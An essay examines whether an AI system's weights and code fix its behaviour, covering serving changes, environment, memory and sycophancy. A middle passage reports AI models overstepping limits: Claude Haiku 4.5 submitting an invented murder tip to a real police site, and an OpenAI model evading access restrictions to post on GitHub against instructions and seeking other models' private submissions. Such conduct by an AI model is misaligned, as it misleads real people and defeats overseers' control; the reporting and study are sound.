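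Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one company, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and probably missed smaller ones because their threshold for detecting a change was strict. They found no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, while the other seven companies had 34 in 31.5, about four times the rate. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might reasonably expect more stability.

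The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Most services don't reveal probabilities. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used near ties between tokens to detect changes to the model. At temperature zero, they sent each of many short prompts three times and kept those that got more than one answer. For such a prompt, two tokens are almost equally likely, so even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same token each time. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes.

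That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different tests, thresholds and endpoints, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes became more common. One of the eight changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected an old model name to an entirely different model.

Miao and colleagues compare a suspect service with a trusted one by asking both to choose from short lists, such as numbers, letters or colors, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit of five questions, each answered 50 times, cost between $0.003 and $0.048. On 16 recent models, the method nearly always detected when one model had been substituted for another. In simulations, it also estimated the share of requests going to a substitute, with a typical error of about six percentage points when the true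 share was half.

The method also detected a difference when only the model's configuration had changed. For one DeepSeek model, adding an instruction to answer directly, answer in lower case, choose evenly or reply in a set data format led the audit to detect a difference at least 99% of the time. An instruction to choose evenly is bound to affect a test of which options a model favors, but the audit also detected a difference after the seemingly harmless request for lower-case answers.

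These audits show that something has changed but not why. The cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or a new library. A dishonest seller could also recognize the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Does all of this count as code?

A defender of the determinacy premise can argue that none of these cases contradicts it. Templates, parsers, compilers and routing rules are software, and a system prompt is text that the software supplies, so all of them belong to κ. Two hosts that serve Kimi K2 with different templates are therefore running different code. They fail the duplicate test's first condition, so the premise doesn't require them to behave the same.

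This reply is correct, but it makes κ very large. For Claude in the summer of 2025, κ would have to include the compiler, the configuration of the TPU servers and the rules for spreading requests among servers. These changed on at least six dates between August 5 and September 4. Li and colleagues include time in their definition of a hosted model, along with the provider, the protocol and the context limit. On that definition, the premise describes the system on one date, and its author would have to add the date to the formula.

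Even a complete copy of the software from a given date would leave out some of what determined the model's behavior. Because Anthropic's routing was sticky, two customers who sent the same message could get different servers depending on where their earlier requests had gone. The compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes. The code contains the rules for both cases, but how they apply depends on the state of the servers at the time.

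The larger difficulty is that few people know which κ they are using. A researcher who reports a result for "Kimi K2" has named the weights and perhaps the host, but probably not the template, the parser or the precision. The team behind *compar:IA* says it can't verify whether a closed service's reply comes from the language model alone or also depends on routing and other processing. Even Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the lost reasoning in Claude Code, and afterwards decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version.

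Even if the whole stack fixes a system's behavior on a particular day, that may be of little use to someone relying on a test from an earlier day. Suppose a regulator examines the refund agent in March and approves it. The approval rests on the template, system prompt, router and precision the company was using then. An hourly check that costs as much per year as a cup of coffee might show the regulator in May that something had changed, but only the company could say what.

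## How much of what an agent does is decided by its environment?

Even if a company froze every part of its serving stack, it would not control what databases, websites and customers send back to its agent. Within a single job, the response to the agent's first action can change everything the agent does afterwards.

### The agent loop

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a machine that passes through a series of states. In round r, its state is

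Sᵣ = (G, Cᵣ, Mᵣ, Toolsᵣ, Eᵣ).

G is the user's goal, Cᵣ is the conversation so far, and Mᵣ is whatever the system has remembered or retrieved. Toolsᵣ is the set of tools it can use, and Eᵣ is the condition of the outside world. For the refund agent, Eᵣ includes the order database, the clock and the queue of waiting customers. The code builds the model's context from this state but leaves much of it out. For example, the database is part of the state from the start, but none of it enters the context until the agent looks up an order.

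Each round has four steps:

- The model and decoder write a sequence of tokens, Yᵣ.
- The parser turns the tokens into an action: Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ).
- The environment returns an observation: Oᵣ = ℰ(Aᵣ; Eᵣ).
- The code updates the state: Sᵣ₊₁ = Update(Sᵣ, Yᵣ, Aᵣ, Oᵣ).

The weights and code carry out every step except the third, where ℰ stands for how the outside world responds. The boundary isn't always sharp. A calculator built into the agent could count as part of κ because it always returns the same result for the same sum, but a live order database couldn't, because what it returns for order A173 depends on Eᵣ, which a warehouse worker may change at any minute.

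### One agent, two databases

In this example, two copies of the refund agent have the same weights, code and seed, and both run on batch-invariant kernels. They receive the same customer message, and only the database entry for order A173 differs. For simplicity, each copy draws one random number per action. The invented scores in round 2 are the same four numbers as before, attached to different options.

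| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: random draw | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Round 1: action | Look up order A173 | Look up order A173 |
| Round 1: observation | Warehouse lost the parcel | Customer signed for the parcel |
| Round 2: probability of looking up again | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Round 2: probability of escalating | 0.637 | 0.019 |
| Round 2: probability of asking | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| Round 2: probability of denying | 0.019 | 0.637 |
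| Round 2: random draw | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Round 2: action | Escalate | Deny |

The copies are identical up to the observation. After that their contexts differ, so the model computes different probabilities, and the same draw of 0.50 selects a different option for each copy. One customer's case goes to a person for review, and the other customer gets a refusal.

Sharing a seed helps even less as the job goes on. Each token of a reply uses one random number, so if copy A's reply is 40 tokens long and copy B's is 60, the copies start the next round at different places in the generator's sequence.

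An agent also influences what its environment sends back, so a small difference in sampling can lead to different observations. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that writes a database query for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by a few tokens but return different rows, even though the database is the same. Different observations in two logs therefore aren't proof that the environment changed. To tell whether it did, Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the context, output, action and tool result at every round, and replaying the recorded results when repeating a run.

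### Machines with inputs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out the general form of this problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in machines and living things. He defines a determinate machine as one whose rule allows only one next state from any given state. A machine with input, like Turing's wheel with its lever, has several such rules, and something outside the machine sets which one applies. His example, R, has four states and three settings. The table gives the next state for each combination of state and setting.

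| Setting | From a | From b | From c | From d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | d | d | b |
| 2 | b | a | d | c |
| 3 | d | c | d | b |

Ashby then couples R to another machine, P, whose state determines R's setting. P moves from i to k, and from j or k to i. R uses setting 2 when P is in i or k, and setting 3 when P is in j. If R starts at a and P at i, R alternates between a and b forever. Ashby calls the pair a "new machine of completely determined behaviour".

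If P starts at j instead, R goes a, d, c, d, c and never visits b or returns to a, even though R has the same table and starting state in both cases. If R is the agent and P is its environment, R fails the duplicate test, and the machine is small enough to check this by hand. The pair is determinate, but R's table and starting state alone don't determine R's path.

The table also shows that the environment matters more in some states than in others. R moves from c to d under every setting. Similarly, if a refund agent's code passes every claim above $1,000 to a person, no database entry can change the agent's next action when a customer claims $1,500.

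One machine, P, can affect another, R, without R affecting P. An agent and its environment are usually coupled with feedback, Ashby's term for when each machine sets the other's input. When a refund agent issues a credit, for example, the database changes, and the agent's next lookup returns something different. Ashby traces an example of each kind of coupling, and in both the pair of machines follows a single path.

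Ashby also explains why it is tempting to keep adding arguments to F. If someone records only a pendulum's angle, the same angle can lead to different next angles, because the pendulum may be swinging either way. Recording its angular velocity too removes the ambiguity. Ashby wrote that experimenters routinely change their list of variables until each state has one successor. Adding arguments works well for the seed, which is a single number, tolerably for the batch, and badly for the environment. Ashby noted that a free-living organism's inputs include all the conditions in which it lives, and much the same is true of an agent with a web browser.

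In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer models an agent and its environment as two coupled systems and holds that their interaction is in general "jointly responsible for the agent's behavior". He later argued in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* that the proper unit for explaining behavior is the whole system of brain, body and environment. On this view, we can't say what the weights and code make an agent do without specifying its environment.

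Beer treats an agent's success in the same way, as a constraint that the paths of the coupled system of agent and environment must satisfy. For the refund agent, the constraint might be that it never denies a refund for a lost parcel. The agent might satisfy this constraint when its database is accurate but violate it when staff update the database a day late.

Ashby's account partly protects the determinacy premise. He requires that coupling leave each machine the same machine, so R's table is a fact about R alone, whatever drives it. A defender can call this table R's behavior and say that the agent's policy is likewise fixed, whatever the environment does. But the premise as stated was about what the system does in response to a prompt. That corresponds to R's path, which depends on what drives R.

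### Does interaction go beyond algorithms?

The computer scientist Peter Wegner drew a much bolder conclusion from a similar observation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has all its input on a tape when it starts. In 1997 Wegner argued that a system that exchanges messages with the world while it runs can do things no algorithm can. One of his examples was a person who can't play chess but can win half the games against two masters at once by copying each master's moves onto the other board. His more formal argument was that no finite tape can hold an interactive system's input, because whoever sends it can always add more.

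van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2000), in *On the Power of Interactive Computing*, give an example in which the difference matters. A component receives an endless stream of 0s and 1s and must answer with nothing but 1s exactly when the stream contains finitely many 1s. The environment begins by sending 1s. If the component ever answers 0, the environment sends 0s from then on, so the stream has finitely many 1s and the component has answered wrongly. If it never answers 0, the environment keeps sending 1s, and the component is wrong again. No component can succeed, since the environment chooses its inputs after seeing the answers.

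Wegner's critics mostly objected to his claim about computability. In *Why Church's thesis still holds* (1998), Prasse and Rittgen pointed out that his definition of computability differed markedly from the classical one. The thesis they defended, usually called the Church-Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) gave the most relevant reply in *Are there new models of computation?*. In their example, a computer learns from what people type into it while a paper tape records every keystroke. At the end of the computer's working life, someone feeds the tape to an identical computer with the same starting program, which passes through the same states and produces the same outputs. They concluded that interactive and taped input differ only trivially. They also showed that an ordinary Turing machine can be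 made interactive if, instead of halting, it returns to its starting state and reads more input while keeping its earlier notes.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had made a similar point the year before in *Principles of Problem Solving* (2006), a blog post about a later article by Wegner and Dina Goldin. He granted that the original Turing machine does not model interaction, but argued that it can still simulate interactive computation and that the Church-Turing thesis was never a claim about how computation happens. In the comments, Goldin observed that critics called her work both trivially right and completely wrong, and asked how it could be both.

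The critics may have had two claims in mind. It is trivially true that a Turing machine with a fixed tape does not take part in a conversation, but false, on the classical definition, that conversations let a machine compute something new. A commenter who defended Wegner compared a live cross-examination with one in which the lawyer must write every question beforehand. If every answer is yes or no, a lawyer could prepare for 20 questions by writing a tree of 1,048,575 questions before the trial, one for each point the examination might reach. The witness's answers would still decide which 20 questions the court heard.

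So the critics are right that an interactive machine computes a fixed function of its input history, but this supports the determinacy premise less than it may seem to. The second computer can reproduce the first one's behavior only because somebody recorded the first one's inputs. That record is complete only when the first computer's run is over, so it doesn't yet exist when a system's weights and code are released.

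Cockshott and Michaelson imagined a computer with a blank disk and a startup chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits (about 64 kilobytes). If its program takes no outside input, then however long it runs, everything it writes can contain no more information than the chip held, plus one bit for whether the disk began as all 0s or all 1s. The limit disappears once the program accepts input, and they conceded that, to this extent, the distinction between isolated and interactive machines "has some practical validity". The refund agent's replies likewise contain facts, such as the date on which a parcel went missing, that nobody could extract from θ and κ.

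### Running the same task many times

Researchers can estimate how much an agent's results vary by giving it the same task repeatedly. They often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and the runs are independent, pass@5 is 99.97% but pass^5 is 33%.

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, cubing 0.75 gives an estimate of 0.42 for pass^3, the probability that it succeeds in three runs out of three. This method overstates the true value on average. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of three runs in which all three succeeded, here 20 of 56, or 0.36. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the uncertainty of such estimates and separates variation between runs of one task from differences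 between tasks.

An agent's average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 19.3% of individual runs on 87 tasks. If every task had that same chance of success, the agent would pass all five runs on only about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 12 tasks, or 13.8%. It passed some but not all runs on another 12, with an average success rate of about two runs in five, judging from these figures. Running each task once wouldn't show which tasks the agent passes reliably and which it passes only sometimes.

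The same study compared several models on 50 repeated tasks, keeping the tasks and conditions the same for each model. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18.0% for a GPT model to 46.0% for Sonnet, so instability depends on the agent as well as the task.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a measure that separates consistency from ability. Its example is an airline's agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts. The measure compares the variation between runs with the most that is possible at the agent's overall success rate. An agent that succeeds at the same 60 of 100 tasks every time is fully consistent and has an average pass^5 (the chance that five attempts at a task all succeed) of 60%, while an agent with a 60% chance on each task has a pass^5 of about 8%. The paper also measures whether an agent takes the same kinds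 of action in each run, and in the same order. Testers can leave these measures out of the overall score where flexibility is useful, since two routes may lead to the same correct refund.

Repeated runs alone don't show whether variation in an agent's behavior comes from sampling or from the environment. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives agents 19 tasks with ten simulated tools that always return the same result to the same call, so any difference between runs must come from the model or how it is served. The paper cites an earlier question-answering experiment in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and those that varied more failed more often.

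Tests with simulated tools measure only one side of the division between agent and environment. To measure both, a tester could save several versions of the environment and run the agent many times in each. Suppose the refund agent approves 90% of requests when the database shows a lost parcel and 10% when it shows a delivered one, and half the parcels are lost. The overall approval rate is then 50%, so the variance of the yes-or-no result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each version of the database, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The environment accounts for the other 0.16, or 64% of the total.

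If 95% of the parcels are lost, the same agent's approval rate is 86% and the total variance is 0.120. Sampling still contributes 0.09, so the environment's share falls to about 25%, even though the weights, code and tools haven't changed. How much of an agent's behavior its environment decides therefore depends partly on the range of situations it meets, and a figure from one test suite may not hold in use.

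Changing what an agent can learn from its surroundings may also change its consistency. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents try to rebuild circuits by experimenting on their pins, with or without guidance about what the circuit does. Each agent attempted 18 tasks twice in each setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 5 tasks without guidance and 7 with it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 6 tasks either way, but with guidance the average gap between its two runs' scores fell from 16.0 to 7.1 percentage points. The gap widened for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Differences of two tasks in 18 could easily be chance, and two other models were consistent only because both their runs scored near zero.

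### When a test reaches the real world

The environment can also determine what an agent has done, even if it has no influence on the agent's tokens. If two copies of an agent submit the same false statement through identical web forms, one on a practice site and the other on a live site, only the second has misled somebody.

On July 18, 2026, during a test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a public Philadelphia website for such tips. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms. Because the website was real, the model submitted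 a false tip in a murder case, whereas the same action on a mock site would only have added a line to a test log.

The model invented a witness's memory, and the environment determined who received it. But the tendency to invent one presumably comes from the weights and instructions, and the invention would have been a worrying result on a mock site too.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 with other cases, some involving federal, state and local government websites. In these cases Claude had submitted forms it should not have, or got around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were less severe than some earlier incidents. Outsiders can't easily check that assessment because the report did not name the organizations. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously disclosed other cases, including hacks of third-party websites. The Philadelphia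 police publicly called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access for models in this part of training, which changes the environment but not the model's weights.

OpenAI described a different problem in July 2026 with a model designed to work alone for very long periods on hard, open-ended tasks. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI suspended access to the model after it misbehaved during limited, monitored internal use in ways that safety tests before deployment had missed.

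In one case, researchers asked the model to compete on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly, and told it to post its results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent over an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its access to outside sites, then posted the results on GitHub. It followed the instructions in its environment over the researchers'. A test without the benchmark's instructions would not have created this conflict.

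In another case, the model learned that other models had already solved its problem and tried to reach their private submissions. Its messages included only a few isolated steps and no explanation of what it was attempting. OpenAI concluded that the behavior of such models can be judged only over a whole task. It retrained the model to keep track of users' instructions during long jobs and added a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions and can stop a session.

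These tasks are hard to test thoroughly because they are long. If an environment can respond in only three ways at each step, a 20-step task has about 3.5 billion possible histories, and an agent working for hours takes many more than 20 steps. OpenAI has also cautioned that safety tests before deployment will never fully match how people use such models.

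## What changes when a system remembers?

A refund agent with no persistent memory starts every job in the same state. If the software saves notes, one customer's conversation can change how the agent treats the next customer. The notes are text that the software adds to the model's context in later sessions, whereas further training would store a lesson in the weights.

### How current products store and use notes

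| Product | Who writes the memory | Where it is kept | What enters the next context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Mostly the model, in the background; the user can correct it | OpenAI's systems | Details the software judges relevant to the message |
| Claude's chat app | Mostly the model, during the chat; the user can edit it | Anthropic's systems, with separate memory for each project | Saved topics, plus past chats when Claude searches for them |
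| Claude Code, instruction files | The programmer or their employer | Files on the computer, often stored with the project's code | The files for the current folder and those above it, in full |
| Claude Code, automatic notes | The model | Files on one computer | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index; other notes when the model opens them |

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, saved single facts during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's 2026 post *Dreaming* explains how a background process began supplementing those saved facts in 2025 and now handles most of ChatGPT's memory. The process writes memories from past chats and revises them as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

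ChatGPT may also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for this context only when it is likely to improve a reply. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it may leave details out. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

Claude's chat app used to rewrite a summary of the user's conversations every 24 hours, so if a deadline changed at noon, a chat that evening might not have reflected it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude now saves short topic files while the user is chatting. By default it doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion. Because projects have their own memory, the same question can get a different answer inside a project than outside it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and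 memory to build on previous context* adds that Claude can search earlier chats, and that each search appears in the conversation as a tool call.

People give Claude Code instructions in plain text files called CLAUDE.md, which anyone with access can open and change. Each file can apply to a whole organization, one user or one project. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says the software joins these files, starting with the broadest, and sends them to the model as a user message after the system prompt. If two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

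Claude also writes its own notes about things like how to build the project or which style the programmer prefers. These notes stay on one computer, so a programmer who works on the same project on a laptop and a desktop has two sets. Claude Code could therefore behave differently on the two machines, even with the same model, software version and project files.

### The reply depends on the history

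With memory, the formula for a deployed system needs a time t, which counts the conversations so far:

y(t) = F(θ, κ, x(t), s, h, m(t), e)

m(t+1) = W(m(t), x(t), y(t))

θ(t+1) = θ(t)

W, the rule for writing memory, takes the old notes, the latest message and the latest reply, and returns new notes. The weights don't change, but F can give different replies to the same message on Monday and Thursday because the notes, m, have changed.

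W belongs to the code, but it often uses the model to choose what to save, so the weights affect the notes too. The formula is slightly too simple for current products, because ChatGPT's background process also needs the date, and a user who edits a note changes m without going through W.

Two conversations usually leave different notes if their order is reversed. Starting from m(0), the notes after two conversations are

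m(2) = W(W(m(0), x(0), y(0)), x(1), y(1)).

If W keeps only the most recent item, for example, m(2) holds whichever conversation came second. The formula also includes replies, so an agent's own actions help determine what it will remember.

### Two refund agents, one set of customers

Suppose two copies of the refund agent start with identical weights, code and seeds, and both use greedy decoding. Each counts the lost-parcel claims it has closed itself and how many of them were false. Once a copy has closed four such claims, the code adds both counts to its context.

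Both copies then serve the same 20 customers, four of whom make false claims. Copy A happens to meet those four first, so its tally reads "4 of 4 false". With that line in the context, escalation scores higher than looking up the order, so copy A passes the next customer to staff. They close the case, and it never enters the tally. The same happens with the other 15 honest customers, so copy A never gets the evidence that would correct its tally.

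Copy B meets the honest customers first and the fraudulent ones last. It looks up every order and closes every case, so its tally ends at "4 of 20 false". Customer 21 then sends both copies the message from the earlier examples, "refund order please". The table gives invented scores, and copy B's milder tally leaves the original ones unchanged.

| | Copy A: "4 of 4 false" | Copy B: "4 of 20 false" |
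|---|---|---|
| Score for looking up the order | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Score for escalating | 2.85 | 1.35 |
| Score for asking a question | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score for denying the refund | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Greedy action | Escalate | Look up the order |
| Chance of denial if sampling at T = 1 | 0.078 | 0.019 |

Copies A and B had served the same people, but copy A sends customer 21 to a person, while copy B checks the order. If the company switched to sampling, copy A would be four times as likely to deny the refund outright.

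### Does the order of events matter in practice?

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls performance path-dependent if an agent's expected score on a test task varies with the content and order of the tasks it did before. In a preliminary study, giving agents the same tasks in two different orders changed how they ranked against each other.

The main experiment tested eight kinds of memory with one frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent first attempted a test task with no relevant experience, then worked through five tasks chosen to help with it and 100 more, most of which were chosen either to help or to interfere. The agent repeated the test task at intervals but never stored its attempts at it, so any change in score had to come from the other tasks or from chance.

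One of the simplest agents looks up its most similar past attempts before each task. On programming problems, judging from the averages that Yang and colleagues report, the five helpful tasks raised its score on the test task by about 20 percentage points. During the next 100 tasks, most of them interfering, its score averaged about 15 points below that peak. Memory did not always improve overall results. Under the same conditions, one agent with memory solved 71.0% of all its programming tasks and another solved 62.0%, while the model with no memory solved 67.7%.

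*RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order more directly by storing the same records forwards and backwards. The histories were short, with four to seven records per user, and the text, dates and answering model stayed the same. The main memory program grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. One question was about a user's experience of making a budget. When the program processed the records forwards, it kept one about some later financial activities. When it processed them in reverse, it kept the one about the budget, which contained the answer.

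Across 63 questions, the records kept under the two orders were almost entirely different. Xu and colleagues then tested models on 33 questions for which one order had dropped a record that supported the right answer. Models answered 88% correctly with the record and 21% without it. Putting the record back raised the score to 88% again, while adding an irrelevant record of the same length raised it only to 28%. This is good evidence that the missing content caused the errors.

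The program they used is unusually sensitive to order because it always keeps the last record to arrive and groups even slightly similar records. A method that summarized the records changed the wording of the notes but mostly kept the same sources, so products that summarize may lose less.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with the evidence on order. It found that the amount an agent had stored mattered more than the order in which it arrived. The researchers measured how often office assistants did something unsafe, such as revealing one patient's details to another, as ordinary work accumulated in memory. When they completely shuffled the stored interactions, violations still increased with the length of the history for several of the eight memory designs, though one design's violation rate dropped substantially.

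The two findings are compatible, because order can change many individual answers without changing the average much. Another program that Xu and colleagues tested keeps only the three most recent records. Its answers under the two orders disagreed 49 percentage points more often than repeated answers to one fixed prompt did, but its average accuracy differed by only about 3 points. A company that monitors only its agent's average performance would miss this effect, even though the order of the records could cause a wrong answer for an individual customer.

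### How harmless notes cause harm

Al-Tawaha and colleagues had to separate the effect of memory from changes in the work. When they ran an agent with memory on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose over time, but they also rose for an agent with no memory. The emails had become more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

The researchers saved copies of each agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave each copy the same 40 test messages, without letting it store anything new. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent without memory replied safely to the same message and they could match the unsafe content to a stored item. In two simulated offices, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of 30% to 50%, while one that relied on recent material mostly stayed between 10% and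 20%. These rates apply to the chosen test messages and don't estimate how often violations happen in ordinary use.

In one example that involved no attacker, a system read two authorized emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance and the other promising a colleague £25,000. It stored the summary that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the system promised £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email.

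The team also tested agents that can use a programmer's files and passwords. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine notes made them more likely to expose a password in all seven combinations of model and platform. The team ran only 20 tests for each, and some of the differences are small. GPT-5.4's rates of 10% on one platform and 30% on another represent two and six failures, respectively.

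Memory can also change the settings an agent chooses when it acts. For example, a refund agent with the note "this customer hates waiting" might skip a fraud check on a large claim. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personal traits such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, then gave agents tasks to which those traits did not apply. The agents chose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored notes were neutral. The researchers repeatedly refined the scenarios as a stress test, so everyday rates are probably lower.

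### Does memory make a system agree with its user?

Models sometimes give up a correct answer to agree with a user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Memory can make sycophancy last beyond one conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes agents that accept a user's claim, write it into the user's profile and rely on it in a later chat, when they can no longer see the original conversation.

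In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory adds to a model's tendency to adopt a user's mistakes. For each of 598 questions in science, medicine and morals, they generated a conversation in which a user holds a plausible wrong view. The model then answered the question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from the conversation. They counted how often a model that was right with no context switched to the user's wrong answer when given the conversation or the notes. These are the results for GPT-5.2.

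| Context | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes contain less information than the conversation but have a much larger effect, at least on moral questions. Bensal and colleagues think the main reason is that the systems often save the user's opinion and drop the assistant's objection to it. When the assistant argued back instead of supporting the user, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant says, but hardly changed with Mem0. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides lowered the rate from 41% to 12.8%. Much of the effect therefore depends on the writing rule W.

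The same mechanism can improve answers. When the user's view was right, stored notes moved models from a wrong moral answer to the right one 72% to 87% of the time.

Results from real users are less uniform. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Profiles written from that history produced the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits the results for extracted notes. But the effect varied with the model and the type of context, and some models became more agreeable even when the added text had nothing to do with the user.

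Extra text alone could therefore explain part of the increase in some studies. It is unlikely to explain Mem0's results on moral questions, because Mem0's notes added only 47 tokens on average, far fewer than the whole conversation. The two studies also used different measures. Bensal and colleagues looked for a switch to a known wrong answer, while Jain and Park looked for overly affirmative replies, which can be annoying without being false.

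### Is the memory part of the system?

Ashby thought it may be a mistake to ask where a memory is. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he imagines visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes by. The behavior makes no sense until the friend explains that a car hit the dog six months ago. Ashby argued that observers appeal to memory to fill the gap when they can't see part of the present system, and that memory is not a thing the dog possesses, like a patch of black hair.

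Like the visitor, customer 21 sees behavior she can't explain without knowing the past. Copy A escalates her ordinary request, and she could explain this only by knowing about its bad first morning. An engineer who opens the tally doesn't need to know about that morning, because "4 of 4 false" is part of the copy's present state, and any copy with the same tally would do the same thing, whatever its history. ChatGPT's users are somewhere in between, because they can read a summary of its memory but not everything it draws on.

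In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers take the opposite approach and extend the boundary of the mind beyond the body. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes facts in a notebook he always carries. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but whose notebook wrongly says 51st Street. They hold that Otto and his twin have different beliefs, which makes this close to a duplicate test for people.

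Clark and Chalmers don't count every record as part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto always has his notebook with him, can use it easily, trusts what it says without checking, and wrote the entries because he accepted them at the time. They were less sure that the last condition was necessary. By these standards, the notes that Claude Code loads at the start of every session have a fairly good claim to be part of the system. An email in a connected Gmail account that ChatGPT has never opened has almost no claim. Instruction files are harder to place, because somebody else wrote them and Claude may not follow them.

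If the tally is part of the agent's surroundings, copies A and B are the same system in two different situations. They fail the duplicate test, as two agents with different order databases do, and the determinacy premise is false for them. If the tally is part of the agent, A and B have become different systems, and a defender of the premise can say their different behavior does not show one system doing two things.

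That defense is consistent, but it doesn't help a company that wants to rely on its tests. The system it tested in March had an empty tally, and on this view that system stopped existing in April, when the first few customers wrote in. The premise is also about weights and code, and the tally is neither. If the tally counted as code, the agent would have a new version after every case it closed. It is more reasonable to count a project's CLAUDE.md file as code, since programmers often store it with the code and review changes to it in the same way.

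On Ashby's view, the result depends on which variables the tester lists. Two copies with the same θ and κ may disagree unless m and the remaining arguments also match.

### Notes that exist and notes nobody has written

Once a note exists, a tester can copy it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying an agent's memory when repeating a run, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues showed that this works in practice by testing saved copies. Copying is easy with Claude Code, whose notes are ordinary files. An outsider can't do the same with ChatGPT, but OpenAI presumably could. Someone with enough access can therefore test what an agent would do with any memory that already exists.

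The refund agent's tally is empty on release day, and its later contents depend on claims that customers have yet to make. A tester who has all of θ, κ and m(0) therefore knows the rule for updating the tally but not what the tally will contain.

A developer can still limit what the future notes might contain. If the tally stops after 20 claims, it has only 231 possible values, from "0 of 0" to "20 of 20", and a tester could try a message with each of them before release. The tester could not do this with 200 lines of free text. But even with all 231 results, the tester would not know which tally the agent will have when customer 21 writes in, because that depends on who writes in before her and in what order.

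## What happens to the claim when the weights change after release?

In the formulas for memory, the notes changed from one conversation to the next while the weights stayed the same, θ(t+1) = θ(t). If a developer goes on training the model after release, that line becomes

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), D(t)).

D(t) is the usage data that goes into the update, such as users' ratings or the model's successful attempts at a task. U is the update rule, which covers the training procedure, its settings and its definition of a good answer. Weights can change after release in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who starts the change and how often it happens.

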